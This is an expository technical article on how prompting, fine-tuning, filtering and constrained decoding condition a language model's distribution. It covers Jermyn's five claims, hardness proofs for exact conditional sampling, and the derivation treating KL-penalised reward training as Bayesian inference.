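# Conditioning language models by prompting and by fine-tuning: which conditions each can implement

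## What it means to condition a language model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible text in its alphabet and generates new text by sampling from those probabilities. Developers first train the model to predict a very large body of text, mostly from the internet, and the result, before any further training, is called the base model. Most users want something more specific than a random page of the internet, such as an answer to a question, a polite reply, or a story without bloodshed. The two main ways to get it are to put a prompt before the text the model will write and to fine-tune the model, which means training it further so that its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) change.

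Prompting and fine-tuning can both be described as conditioning a probability distribution. Conditioning a distribution on a fact means discarding every outcome that contradicts the fact and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. On this view, a prompt or a round of fine-tuning turns the base model's distribution over text into that same distribution given some condition c. We can then ask which conditions each method can implement, and whether anyone can tell which condition a given round of fine-tuning has imposed.

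### From tokens to a distribution over texts

Before a model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary that are usually words or parts of words. The standard procedure for building the vocabulary is byte-pair encoding, which Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026) illustrate in *Large Language Models* with the string abcababc. The vocabulary starts as the letters a, b and c. The most common pair of neighbours is ab, so the procedure adds a symbol d for it and rewrites the string as dcddc. The most common pair is now dc, and replacing it with a new symbol e gives ede. The string is now three symbols long instead of eight, and the vocabulary has grown from three symbols to five. On English text, the same steps turn an alphabet on the order of a hundred characters into a vocabulary on the order of ten thousand tokens, in which most common words are single tokens.

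Given any sequence of tokens, the model supplies a probability for each possible next token. The product of these probabilities along a text is the probability of the whole text x = x₁, x₂, …, xₙ:

π(x) = π(x₁) · π(x₂ | x₁) · π(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · π(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

This product rule holds for any distribution over sequences. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) points out that language models use the rule to define a distribution, by multiplying the next-token probabilities they have learned. Because texts differ in length, *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) adds an end symbol, which can occur at any step and ends the text.

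For a condition c, write π(c) for the total probability of all the texts that satisfy it. The conditional distribution is then

π(x | c) = π(x) / π(c) if x satisfies c, and 0 if it does not.

For example, a made-up model might write only two-word texts. Its first word is "Farmers" with probability 0.6 and "Soldiers" with probability 0.4. The next word is "rested" with probability 0.9 after "Farmers", and "fought" with probability 0.75 after "Soldiers".

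| Text | Base model | Given that the first word is "Soldiers" | Given that nobody fights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers rested | 0.54 | 0 | 0.84 |
| Farmers fought | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| Soldiers rested | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Soldiers fought | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0 |

The middle column needs no calculation, because the model already gives the probabilities of the second word after "Soldiers". The last column does need one, because its condition affects both words. Fighting can only occur in the second word, but conditioning on it also raises the probability of "Farmers" as the first word from 0.60 to 0.84, since farmers seldom fight. No single next-token probability in the model gives this figure, because it depends on everything that might follow. Conditioning can shrink the distribution's support, which is the set of texts with more than zero probability, or leave it unchanged, but it can't make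 an impossible text possible.

### Prompts, supervised fine-tuning and reward training

A hard prompt consists of ordinary tokens placed before the text to be generated, and it does not change the weights. In the notation of *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training* (2026), the prompt is a fixed input that appears after the conditioning bar in every next-token probability, and the probability of a response is the product of those terms. This is the middle column of the table, the base distribution given that the text opens with these tokens. The condition is about tokens, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) calls it an observation conditional, comparing it with a camera trained on a vault. One can condition on the camera showing a diamond, but not on the diamond being there. The model fills in the circumstances most likely to have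 produced the observation.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect examples of the kind of text they want and continue training the model's weights on them with the same next-token objective used in pre-training. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, used about 10,000 examples, while Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, used about a million (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Hubinger and colleagues treat fine-tuning as a way to give a model more evidence than fits in a prompt. They expect it to behave much like further pre-training as long as the examples resemble the pre-training data, but they are warier when the examples are the model's own outputs.

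Reward training gives the model no text to imitate. The model writes responses, a scorer rates them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scorer is a reward model, a second network that developers fit to people's judgements about which of two responses is better. For mathematics or code, a program that checks the answer can take its place. Because a learned scorer is only a proxy for what people want, developers usually add a KL penalty, so that training maximises

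average reward − β · KL(π′ ‖ π)

where π′ is the model in training and π the model it started from. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, is the average of log(π′(x)/π(x)) over the texts that π′ writes, and it is zero when the two models agree. A large β holds π′ close to its starting point, and a small one leaves it freer to chase reward. In the usual recipe, as Lambert describes it, supervised fine-tuning comes first, so the starting point of reward training is often not the base model at all.

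### Jermyn's five claims

In August 2022 Adam Jermyn published a short post, "Conditioning, Prompts, and Fine-Tuning", on the forum LessWrong. It makes five claims:

1. Prompting and fine-tuning can both condition a language model.
2. Prompting can achieve only a restricted range of conditions.
3. Fine-tuning can implement any condition in principle, but not in practice.
4. Even in practice, fine-tuning covers more kinds of condition than prompting.
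5. Nobody understands how the conditions set by fine-tuning generalise, and that looks dangerous.

The claim about prompts follows from Jermyn's definition of a prompt as the condition that certain tokens have known values, for example that the first four words are "Mary had a little" or that the last three are "happily ever after". The second example stretches the term, because a left-to-right model directly gives probabilities for what follows an opening but not for what leads up to a given ending. Jermyn lists three conditions that no choice of fixed tokens can express: that people will rate the text as positive, that the text never involves violence, and that it contains a valid chess game.

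He is right about this. Suppose two peaceful texts, a recipe and a letter, have different tokens at every position. A fixed-token condition that admits both cannot fix any position, because any token it required there would exclude at least one of them. It therefore admits every text, including violent ones. Fixed-token conditions are also a small fraction of all possible conditions. With a vocabulary of two tokens and texts of three tokens, there are 8 possible texts and therefore 256 sets of texts that a condition might pick out. Fixed tokens pick out 27 of those sets, and fixed openings only 15. The gap is much wider with longer texts and larger vocabularies.

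Jermyn's account of what fine-tuning can do relies on a result by Korbak, Perez and Buckley. They showed that reward training with a KL penalty, if it reaches its optimum, reweights the starting model's probability for each text according to that text's reward. A developer could therefore imitate a prompt by giving a very large reward for each required token in its required place. More generally, a suitable reward can produce any shift in the distribution that does not add texts to which the starting model assigns zero probability.

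The qualification "in principle" matters here. Jermyn's counterexample is the condition that a text begin with the factorisation of a large composite number. Such texts exist, and a checker could quickly verify one by multiplying the factors. But training can only reward what the model writes, and the model would need an unrealistic number of tries to write one. Jermyn concludes that fine-tuning suits properties that are easy to judge and not too rare in the model's existing output.

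He also gives an example of his worry about generalisation. If developers reward positive sentiment, the resulting distribution might be that of a world in which people are kinder than the training data suggested, or of a world in which the law restricts what anyone may put on record. Both fit the reward, but they differ in what else they make likely. The kinder world makes stories of people helping one another more likely, while the censored world might make them less likely because it lacks social trust. The post is conceptual and reports no experiments, so it gives a reason for concern but no evidence that any model has generalised in the second way.

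Hubinger and colleagues later distinguished direct from indirect conditions. A direct condition has the form "We observe the following sequence" and spells out the sequence. An indirect condition has the form "We observe some sequence satisfying the following conditions", which a great many sequences may satisfy. Prompts supply direct conditions, while rewards can supply indirect ones by marking which outputs qualify. For example, if an output earns 1 when the picture contains a cat and 0 otherwise, maximising the reward amounts to conditioning on the picture containing a cat. For other rewards, the corresponding condition is less clear. Maximising a score for how beautiful people find a picture could amount to conditioning on a more beautiful world, or just on the scorer's tastes.

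### Describing a condition and imposing it

An obvious objection to the claim that no fixed tokens are equivalent to "this review is positive" is that the prompt could simply include the sentence "The following review is positive". A commenter on the post raised a version of this objection, using a prompt that announces a chess game opening with 1. e4. It seemed possible to sample chess games fairly well that way, and the commenter asked whether the supposed barrier was only a matter of degree. Jermyn conceded that chess had been a poor choice and named the ban on violence as his best example.

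A description in the prompt is also a direct condition, because the model conditions on the presence of the sentence. How close this comes to conditioning on the property it describes depends on how reliably the sentence and the property occur together, and can be calculated with Bayes' rule.

As an invented example, suppose that 60,000 of 100,000 reviews from the base distribution are positive. The sentence "The following review is positive" appears above one in 1,000 of the positive reviews and one in 10,000 of the others, because some writers are sarcastic and some labels are wrong. The sentence therefore appears above 60 positive reviews and 4 others. A perfect model of this distribution, prompted with the sentence, will write a positive review 60 times out of 64, or about 94 per cent of the time, whereas conditioning on the property itself would give 100 per cent. If the sentence were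 ten times rarer above the other reviews, prompting would give 99.3 per cent. It would give 100 per cent only if the sentence never appeared above the other reviews.

There is a second gap, which is easier to overlook. Suppose half of the 60,000 positive reviews are one-liners, but 54 of the 60 with the sentence above them are, because the sentence tends to turn up in language exercises. Nine in ten of the positive reviews that the prompt brings out will be one-liners, when the property alone would give five in ten. Every one of them may be positive and the distribution still wrong. In symbols, with y for the review and D for the description,

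π(y | D) = π(y) · π(D | y) / π(D)

and this matches the conditional on positive reviews only if π(D | y) is the same for every positive review and zero for all the rest.

Prompting works much less well for rare properties. If one text in a million has the property, and the description is again ten times likelier above texts that have it, the prompt raises the share to only about one in 100,000. In an example of this kind, Hubinger and colleagues prompted text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3.5 series, with the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and the model continued by explaining that there is no single solution. That is a sensible prediction, since documents with such titles rarely contain a full solution. When they changed the title to that of a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model wrote a report presented as a full solution. They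 note that this shows only that they got a prediction of a document claiming to solve the problem. These are single samples from a model that had already been through RLHF, so they illustrate the argument but are not measurements.

Better evidence narrows the gap. One proposal is to mark training texts with their date and web address, so that a developer can later condition on an article's source using a mark that has been reliable throughout training. The mark is still an observation, though, and someone could have faked it or got it wrong.

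### Which model is being prompted

All of this applies to a base model, which is trained only to predict text. The chatbots behind the everyday objection follow descriptions well because fine-tuning taught them to. Lambert shows the difference with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's base model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, completed it with George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, an Arizona senator, an executive order and other fragments of web text. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through supervised fine-tuning and reward training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

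An instruction such as "write a positive review" is still a string of fixed tokens when a user gives it to Tülu 3, but the distribution it conditions has changed. Developers have trained the model on many instructions paired with responses that comply, so under the new distribution an instruction is nearly always followed by text that complies with it. In the review example, fine-tuning has removed most of the 4 misleading cases. The prompt works partly because of this earlier training, so a claim that prompting can do whatever fine-tuning can is hard to assess without knowing which model received the prompt. Hubinger and colleagues found that mentioning ARC, which had worked on the fine-tuned model in their example, did not seem to work on davinci, the base model of the earlier GPT-3 series.

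Researchers disagree about how much fine-tuning adds. Some think it mainly selects a style for knowledge the base model already has, so a small set of examples is enough. Lambert agrees that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially, but he rejects the wider conclusion that fine-tuning mainly selects a style. He points to base models that learn long chains of reasoning from reinforcement learning and then score higher on a range of reasoning tests. Even if the first view is right, the base model needs those examples before it reliably treats a description as an instruction.

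### Filtering

In the comments under the post, Jermyn also made his claim about prompts more precise. He explained that fine-tuning can implement some conditions that prompting alone cannot, "without any clever sampling/filtering". He granted that enough filtering of the outputs can produce any condition, in which case his concern becomes efficiency. The commenter then cited soft prompts, which are sequences of trained vectors that need not match any token and can rival fine-tuning in large models. Jermyn counted these as closer to fine-tuning, because they do not condition on any particular token being present in the text.

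Filtering repeatedly draws texts from the model and keeps only those that pass a test for the condition c. The texts that pass follow π(x | c) exactly, whatever c is, provided that the test is accurate and the base model gives some probability to texts that satisfy c. In the two-word model, 64 draws in 100 pass the test for fighting. If only one text in a million meets the condition, it takes a million draws on average to get one that passes.

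So the boundary between prompting and fine-tuning depends on whether a prompt may come with a filter. If it may, prompting can implement any condition within the support, and the disagreement is about how much computation this takes. Filtering and reward training both need a test for the property, and both fail in practice on the factorisation example, where the test is easy but the model almost never produces a text that passes. A filter applies the test to every text it releases, whereas reward training applies it only during training, after which the developer has to trust that the model learned the condition the test was meant to express.

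## Proofs about which conditions a fixed model can be sampled under

Filtering wastes every text that fails the test, and for a rare property that is nearly all of them. A better sampler would steer the model as it writes, so that every finished text satisfies the condition and the probabilities still come out right. For a condition c, the correct probability of the next token is

π(xᵢ₊₁ | x₁ … xᵢ, c) = π(xᵢ₊₁ | x₁ … xᵢ) · π(c | x₁ … xᵢ₊₁) / π(c | x₁ … xᵢ)

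The first term on the right is the model's ordinary next-token probability. The other two are the chances that a text with a given opening will satisfy c once complete. In the two-word model of farmers and soldiers, a text that opens with "Farmers" ends up peaceful with probability 0.9, and before any word is chosen that probability is 0.64. The correct probability of "Farmers" as the first word is therefore 0.6 × 0.9 / 0.64 = 0.84.

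If c is a fixed opening, both probabilities equal 1 once the opening is in place, so prompting requires no computation beyond processing the prompt.

A condition on the ending is different, because finding its probability requires adding up the probabilities of all the texts that end that way, and their number grows exponentially with length. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (Ahmed, Belem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text that ends in the word "love". With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, there are 10⁷⁶ such texts of 20 tokens.

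This is why an ordinary prompt does not condition a model on a "happily ever after" ending, although Jermyn counts that ending as a prompt. A left-to-right model defines such conditionals only implicitly, through Bayes' rule, as Shih, Sadigh and Ermon point out in *Training and Inference on Any-Order Autoregressive Models the Right Way* (2022). Training a second model to write from right to left makes it easy to condition on an ending, as does training one model on many orders or fine-tuning it to fill in missing text. But each method produces a new model, whose probabilities need not match the original model's conditional probabilities.

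Conditioning on an exact length or syllable count is difficult for the same reason. If a line must have twelve syllables, the correct probability of the third word depends on every way the rest of the line could bring the total to twelve.

The sum is manageable for simpler models, such as a first-order Markov model, in which the next word depends only on the previous one. All openings with the same last word and the same number of syllables therefore have the same chance of finishing on twelve syllables. A program can fill in a table of these chances by working backwards from the end of the line. For a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the table has about 120,000 entries. In a modern language model, the next token can depend on everything written so far. Openings with the same last word and syllable count may then need separate entries, and the table can grow as large as the set of possible openings.

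### A model built from a logical formula

*Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) shows that any fast general method for conditioning on length would also solve a counting problem that most computer scientists believe has no fast solution. If that belief is correct, it rules out untried methods as well as known ones.

The problem concerns logical formulas such as "v₁ or v₂", whose variables can each be true or false. Satisfiability (SAT) is the problem of deciding whether any assignment of values makes a given formula true, and #SAT is the problem of counting the assignments that do. #P (pronounced "sharp P") is the class of problems that involve counting solutions, where each solution can be checked fast. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for everything in #P, and #SAT is #P-hard. NP-hardness is the counterpart for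 problems that involve only deciding whether a solution exists. A method is fast if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size.

The proof turns any formula with m variables into a small language model:

1. Each of the first m tokens is 0 or 1 with probability one half. Together they spell out an assignment, and all 2ᵐ assignments are equally likely.
2. If the assignment makes the formula true, the next token is the end symbol.
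3. If it does not, the model writes one of two filler tokens, with equal probability, and then the end symbol.

Every next-token probability in this model is quick to compute because it only requires evaluating the formula on the given values. Counting the end symbol, texts with a satisfying assignment have m + 1 tokens and all others have m + 2. The probability that a text has exactly m + 1 tokens is therefore the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2ᵐ. Multiplying that probability by 2ᵐ gives the number of satisfying assignments, so computing the total probability of the texts of a given length is #P-hard.

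The same hardness result covers conditions on syllable count, since every token can be given one syllable. It also covers filling a gap between a fixed beginning and a fixed ending, since the beginning can be empty and the ending can be the end symbol. The condition is simple, and sampling under it would be easy for a Markov model. It becomes hard when the model's next token may depend on all the preceding text.

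Pachet and Roy prove that computing a probability is hard. They conclude that any exact sampler that corrects the next-token probabilities one by one has to compute such terms. This conclusion does not cover other kinds of samplers, such as filtering, which draws from the exact conditional without computing its total probability. But the same construction shows that no exact sampler can always be fast unless SAT is easy. Every text of m + 1 tokens contains a satisfying assignment, so a single draw would produce a solution whenever there was one.

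Settling for the single most probable text instead of a fair sample does not help in general. In the constructed model, a text with a satisfying assignment is twice as probable as any text without one, because the two filler tokens split the probability of each failed assignment. Finding the most probable text would therefore solve SAT. Pachet and Roy show that this task is NP-hard even without a condition.

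### Masking dead ends

For the formula "v₁ or v₂", the model writes 00, 01, 10 and 11 with probability one quarter each, and only 00 fails to satisfy it. The text has exactly three tokens with probability 3/4, and multiplying by 4 gives the number of satisfying assignments, 3. Conditioning on that length should give 01, 10 and 11 probability one third each.

The usual way to enforce a rule during generation gives a different answer. *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* (Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck, 2024) describes the method. At each step, the software gives zero probability to every token that would make the rule impossible to satisfy, rescales the remaining probabilities and samples a token. In the two-bit case, the rule can still be satisfied after either first bit, so 0 and 1 each keep their probability of one half. The second bit must then be 1 if the first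 was 0, and can be either if the first was 1.

| Text | Correct conditional | Masking dead ends |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 11 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

Every text that masking produces obeys the rule, but 01 appears twice as often as each of the others. A correct sampler would choose 1 as the first bit two thirds of the time, because every text that begins with 1 obeys the rule and only half of those that begin with 0 do. Masking doesn't account for this difference because it only checks whether the text can still obey the rule.

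The error can be much larger. For example, if a text is eleven random bits and the rule is that either the first bit is 1 or the other ten are all 1, then 1,025 texts satisfy the rule, and only one of them begins with 0. That text should have probability 1/1,025, but masking gives it probability 1/2.

Bans on words cause the same error. If software masks the word "fought" in the model of farmers and soldiers, the model produces "Soldiers rested" 40 per cent of the time, whereas conditioning on peace would give 16 per cent. The ban takes effect only after the model has sampled "Soldiers", so it doesn't make that word less likely. Ahmed and colleagues tested a ban on a list of offensive words with Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, using toxic prompts. Without the ban, the model produced a toxic continuation at least once for 38.3 per cent of the prompts. Masking the words reduced this to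 32.4 per cent, and a method that accounts for the whole sentence reduced it to 28.0 per cent with the same list.

Finding the dead ends can also be hard. In the model built from a formula, deciding whether an opening can still lead to a text of the right length is a SAT problem. Masking is practical for constraints such as data formats because the format's rules alone determine which tokens are still allowed.

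### The cost of filtering

Filtering makes none of these errors, but it needs 1/p draws on average for a condition of probability p. Kim, Thonet and colleagues measured this probability for two conditions in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024). When Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, wrote texts of 30 tokens, about one in 435 contained the string "amazing". When a version of GPT-2 continued stories with negative openings, a scorer rated the last sentence as highly positive in about one story in 200.

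Those amounts of computation are manageable, but a condition on a whole text usually gets harder to meet as the text gets longer. Suppose each sentence of a story has a 90 per cent chance of being free of violence, independently of the others. A 50-sentence story then passes about once in 194 draws, and a 200-sentence story about once in 1.4 billion. If sentences really were independent, filtering them one at a time would produce the 200-sentence story after drawing only about 222 sentences. But real sentences depend on those before them, so this method would have the same flaw as masking. It would keep a story that had already reached a battlefield, however unlikely that story was to continue without violence.

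In Jermyn's factorisation example, which is the extreme case, the text has to open with a particular product of two 300-digit primes and then give the primes. A model that guessed 300-digit numbers at random would need more than 10²⁹⁹ draws on average. Better methods than guessing exist, but widely used encryption relies on nobody being able to factor numbers of this size. The SAT proofs do not cover factoring, because nobody has shown that it is NP-hard. The example complements them, though, because they guarantee only that some formulas are hard, whereas factoring seems to be hard for typical products of two large primes.

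### Approximate decoding

Some methods fall between masking and filtering and estimate how likely each opening is to lead to a text that obeys the rule. The whole-sentence method of Ahmed and colleagues first draws a text, which may break the rule, from the model. Around this draw, the software builds a simpler distribution in which the tokens are independent. Each token's probability comes from the model, given the other tokens of the original draw. Because the tokens are independent, the software can condition this simpler distribution exactly on many logical rules. It then draws several texts that obey the rule, weights each to correct for the difference between the simpler distribution and the model, and picks one with probability proportional to its weight. The output always obeys the rule, but its probabilities become exact only as the number of candidates grows without limit.

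With this method, Llama 3 8B solved every Sudoku in a test set with ten missing entries per puzzle, while GPT-4o mini, without it, solved 44.9 per cent. The result shows that the method enforced the rule that no number may repeat in a row, column or square. It is little evidence that the probabilities were right, because if a puzzle has one solution, any method that enforces the rule must give that solution a probability of 1.

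Sequential Monte Carlo extends many partial texts at once. After each step, it resamples them, copying the promising ones and dropping the others. In the two-bit case, 600 partial texts would start as about 300 zeros and 300 ones. If the method correctly estimates that a 0 is half as likely to succeed as a 1, resampling leaves about 200 zeros and 400 ones, which is the correct proportion. How well this works depends on that estimate and on how the method proposes new tokens. Ahmed and colleagues (2025) warn that the number of partial texts needed can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, that a few texts may soon carry nearly all the weight, and that copying those few reduces diversity.

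Their own method estimates the chance of success from sampled continuations. It uses a classifier's gradient, which measures how the score would change if the words changed, to judge many similar continuations without scoring each one. The outputs met conditions on toxicity, sentiment and topic more than 95 per cent of the time without becoming less fluent. But a sampler could do well on both measures and still sample from the wrong distribution, as the table for the two bits shows.

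Kim and colleagues did measure the distribution. They trained a copy of the model to approximate the conditional and then filtered what the copy wrote. Write g for the true conditional, a′ for the trained copy, g′ for its output after filtering, and A for the share of its texts that pass. They prove that

KL(g ‖ a′) = KL(g ‖ g′) + log(1/A)

Neither term on the right can be negative, so bringing the copy closer to the conditional puts a tighter limit on both the error left after filtering and the average number of samples drawn for each one that passes. For texts containing "amazing", the share that passed rose from 0.0023 to 0.416, and the output stayed close to g. For happy endings, the share rose from 0.005 to 0.306.

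Training for "amazing" took 800,000 draws. Plain filtering would have produced about 1,800 texts from that many draws, so training saves draws only for someone who needs more texts than that. A prompt asking for the word also raised the pass rate, without training, but it distorted the distribution. Even after filtering, the prompted texts resembled one another more than samples from the true conditional did, and "amazing" was concentrated near the beginning rather than throughout. This distortion, measured on a real model, is the same kind as the surplus of one-line reviews in the invented example.

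### The same limits on fine-tuned models

These limits also apply to fine-tuning. Even if the hard calculation is done once, during training, the fine-tuned model still generates text from left to right and uses a modest amount of computation on each token. If its distribution were exactly π(x | c), it would be a fast exact sampler for c, and for some conditions no such sampler can exist unless SAT can be solved efficiently.

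Kim and colleagues prove directly that, if P ≠ NP, a fast model can have a conditional that no fast left-to-right model can represent. Their base model writes an instance of a hard problem and then a proposed solution, and the condition is that the solution is valid. Both the model and the validity check are fast. A left-to-right model of the conditional would give a problem nonzero probability only if it had a solution. If that model were fast, computing this probability would be a quick way to find out whether a solution exists. That would contradict P ≠ NP, the assumption that some problems with quickly checkable solutions can't be solved quickly.

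A smaller obstacle, unrelated to hard problems, is that fine-tuning never reduces a token's probability to zero, so it can make violations rare but cannot rule them out. Kim and colleagues conclude that guaranteeing that no violations occur requires some filtering during generation.

An earlier result applies to models regardless of how their parameters were obtained. In *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) consider texts that consist of a formula followed by an assignment that satisfies it. A program can check such a text quickly. Suppose a fast left-to-right model gave positive probability to these texts and to no others. To test whether a formula φ is satisfiable, one could add a new variable v, whose value comes first in the assignment, and give the model the formula "not v, or φ". This formula always has a solution with v false,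 but has one with v true only if φ is satisfiable. The model would therefore give positive probability to "true" as the next token exactly when φ is satisfiable.

More training does not help, because the proof applies however the parameters were obtained, whether from unlimited data and computation or from an oracle. As long as their number grows no faster than a power of the length of the text, the model cannot match the distribution. The proof assumes that even stored parameters of this size would not make SAT easy, which is somewhat stronger than assuming P ≠ NP. Under the same assumption, Lin and colleagues show that for some distributions a model cannot even keep its next-token probabilities within a constant factor of the right ones. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) notes that the next-token probabilities implied by a reward can be NP-hard to approximate even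 when the reward is short to write down and quick to compute.

These proofs qualify Jermyn's claim about what fine-tuning can do "in principle". He says fine-tuning might fail in practice because training would need too many samples. The proofs show that for some conditions, no amount of training would be enough unless the model is enormous, because no suitable weights exist for a smaller one. A model of unlimited size could produce any distribution by storing a table of the right next-token probabilities for every opening. For a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens and texts of up to 20 tokens, such a table has about 10⁸⁰ entries.

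Letting the model write hidden working before its visible text relaxes the limit in some cases. If the number to be factored is not fixed in advance, the model can generate two primes in the hidden working, multiply them, and begin the visible text with the product and its factors. Lin and colleagues show that such models can produce exactly the valid texts for any condition whose solutions are quick to check, provided the hidden tokens come first. If a prompt has already fixed the number, the model has to factor it in the hidden working, and a moderate amount of working will not be enough.

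These are all worst-case results about what happens as texts and formulas grow. They do not show that any particular condition is hard for any particular model. Language models do write lines of twelve syllables, for example, though not reliably. Lin and colleagues leave open whether most quickly checkable conditions are out of reach or only specially constructed ones. Searching for a prompt that produces a given text is a separate problem with its own hardness results. No proof settles whether conditions such as "contains no violence" or "people will rate this as positive" are out of reach. To implement such a condition, a fine-tuned model has to judge from the opening of a text how likely the rest is to comply. That is impossible to do quickly for arbitrary formulas, but it may be fairly easy to judge how likely a story that has just introduced an army is to stay free of violence.

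## The derivation that treats fine-tuning as conditioning

The hardness proofs limit which distributions a model's weights can represent. Separately, reward training with a KL penalty moves the weights towards the distribution given by the reweighting formula that Jermyn's claim about arbitrary conditions relies on. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) derives this formula and interprets it as a Bayesian update.

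### The optimum of reward training

As before, π is the starting model, π′ is the model in training, and training maximises the average reward minus β · KL(π′ ‖ π). Write r(x) for the reward of text x, and define a target distribution

π*(x) = π(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π(x) · exp(r(x)/β) over all texts, so that the probabilities add up to one. The logarithm of the target is log π(x) + r(x)/β − log Z. The divergence of π′ from the target is the average of log π′(x) − log π*(x) over the texts that π′ writes, which comes to

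KL(π′ ‖ π*) = KL(π′ ‖ π) − (average reward)/β + log Z

Multiplying by −β and rearranging gives

average reward − β · KL(π′ ‖ π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π′ ‖ π*)

The left side is the training objective. On the right, Z depends only on the starting model, the reward and β, so training cannot change it. Maximising the objective is therefore the same as minimising the divergence from π*. Since a KL divergence is zero only when the distributions are identical, the unique optimum is π′ = π*.

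The argument predates its use on language models. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that the same proof justifies variational inference, a standard method for approximating Bayesian calculations that are too large to do exactly.

### The reward as evidence

Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence and rescales. The target has this form, with the starting model as the prior and exp(r(x)/β) as the likelihood. A likelihood cannot exceed 1, so Korbak and colleagues assume that rewards are never positive. If the reward has an upper limit, subtracting that limit from every reward satisfies this assumption without changing π*. In their example, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, the likelihood is that probability, and π* is the starting distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

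More commonly, the reward is 1 for texts with some property and 0 for the rest. Subtracting 1 from both rewards gives likelihoods of 1 and exp(−1/β). Training then amounts to conditioning on a signal that accompanies every text with the property and a fraction of the others. That fraction is 37 per cent at β = 1 and 0.7 per cent at β = 0.2. As Hubinger and colleagues describe it, training with a weak penalty treats the observation as close to absolute truth, and training with a strong one produces only a modest update.

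The sentence "The following review is positive" was imperfect evidence too, and it appeared before some kinds of positive review more often than others. A 0-or-1 reward avoids this second problem because it is the same for all positive texts, so it leaves their relative proportions unchanged.

### Four continuations

Suppose a model can finish a review that begins "The film was" in only four ways. It writes "dull" with probability 0.50, "too long" with 0.30, "good" with 0.15 and "superb" with 0.05. The last two are positive and earn reward 1. Before rescaling, the formula multiplies their probabilities by e (about 2.72) at β = 1 and by e⁵ (about 148) at β = 0.2.

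| Continuation | Starting model | Target at β = 1 | Target at β = 0.2 | True conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.50 | 0.372 | 0.016 | 0 |
| too long | 0.30 | 0.223 | 0.010 | 0 |
| good | 0.15 | 0.303 | 0.730 | 0.75 |
| superb | 0.05 | 0.101 | 0.243 | 0.25 |
| Positive in total | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 1 |

"Good" remains three times as likely as "superb" throughout. Only the total for positive text changes, and it approaches 1 as β approaches zero. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives the general formula. If the starting model satisfies the condition with probability A, the target satisfies it with probability

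A · exp(1/β) / (1 − A + A · exp(1/β))

The limit is the starting model conditioned on the property. No positive β reaches it exactly, because every text keeps some probability.

Removing the penalty differs from letting β approach zero. The next table lists the scores of four possible training outcomes and the best score any distribution could achieve.

| Outcome | Average reward | KL from the starting model | Score at β = 1 | Score at β = 0.2 | Score without penalty |
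|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.2 |
| True conditional | 1 | 1.61 | −0.61 | 0.678 | 1 |
| Always "good" | 1 | 1.90 | −0.90 | 0.621 | 1 |
| Always "superb" | 1 | 3.00 | −2.00 | 0.401 | 1 |
| Best possible | – | – | 0.30 | 0.683 | 1 |

Without the penalty, the last three outcomes score the same, as does every other split between "good" and "superb". Dymetman proves that the true conditional is the closest to the starting model among all distributions that satisfy the condition every time. With the penalty, it therefore scores highest of these, however small β is. But at β = 1, the penalty outweighs the reward, so exact conditioning scores worse than leaving the model unchanged.

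Some developers now train reasoning models with β set to zero, and for those models the derivation gives no reason to expect the 3-to-1 ratio to survive. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards a few outputs to the averaging of reward itself. A KL penalty opposes that pressure without removing its cause. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports that diversity keeps falling during training when there is no penalty.

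Korbak and colleagues conclude that RLHF works more because of the penalty than because it maximises reward. They argue that without the penalty, even a perfect reward would leave a model repeating its highest-scoring text. Even in translation, where one might want only the best output, they consider a full distribution useful because it shows how uncertain the model is, and because a model's single most likely output is often poor.

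### Graded rewards

With a graded reward, a very small β conditions on a different property from the one the developer intended. Suppose the reward is the logarithm of the chance that a randomly chosen reader rates the text positive. At β = 1, the target is the starting distribution conditioned on one reader giving a positive rating. At β = 0.1, the formula raises that chance to the tenth power, so the target is conditioned on ten independent readers all giving positive ratings.

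If readers always rate "superb" as positive but "good" only 80 per cent of the time, requiring unanimity almost eliminates "good" as β falls. Among texts that use either word, the starting model uses "superb" 25 per cent of the time. The target uses it 29 per cent of the time at β = 1, 76 per cent at β = 0.1 and more than 99.99 per cent at β = 0.02.

In general, the ratio between two texts' probabilities changes by a factor of exp((r(x) − r(y))/β), so when β is small enough, even a slight difference in reward makes the higher-reward text far more probable than the other. Dymetman shows that the limit as β approaches zero is still a conditional distribution, but the condition is that the text has the highest possible reward. If only one text has that reward, it gets all the probability.

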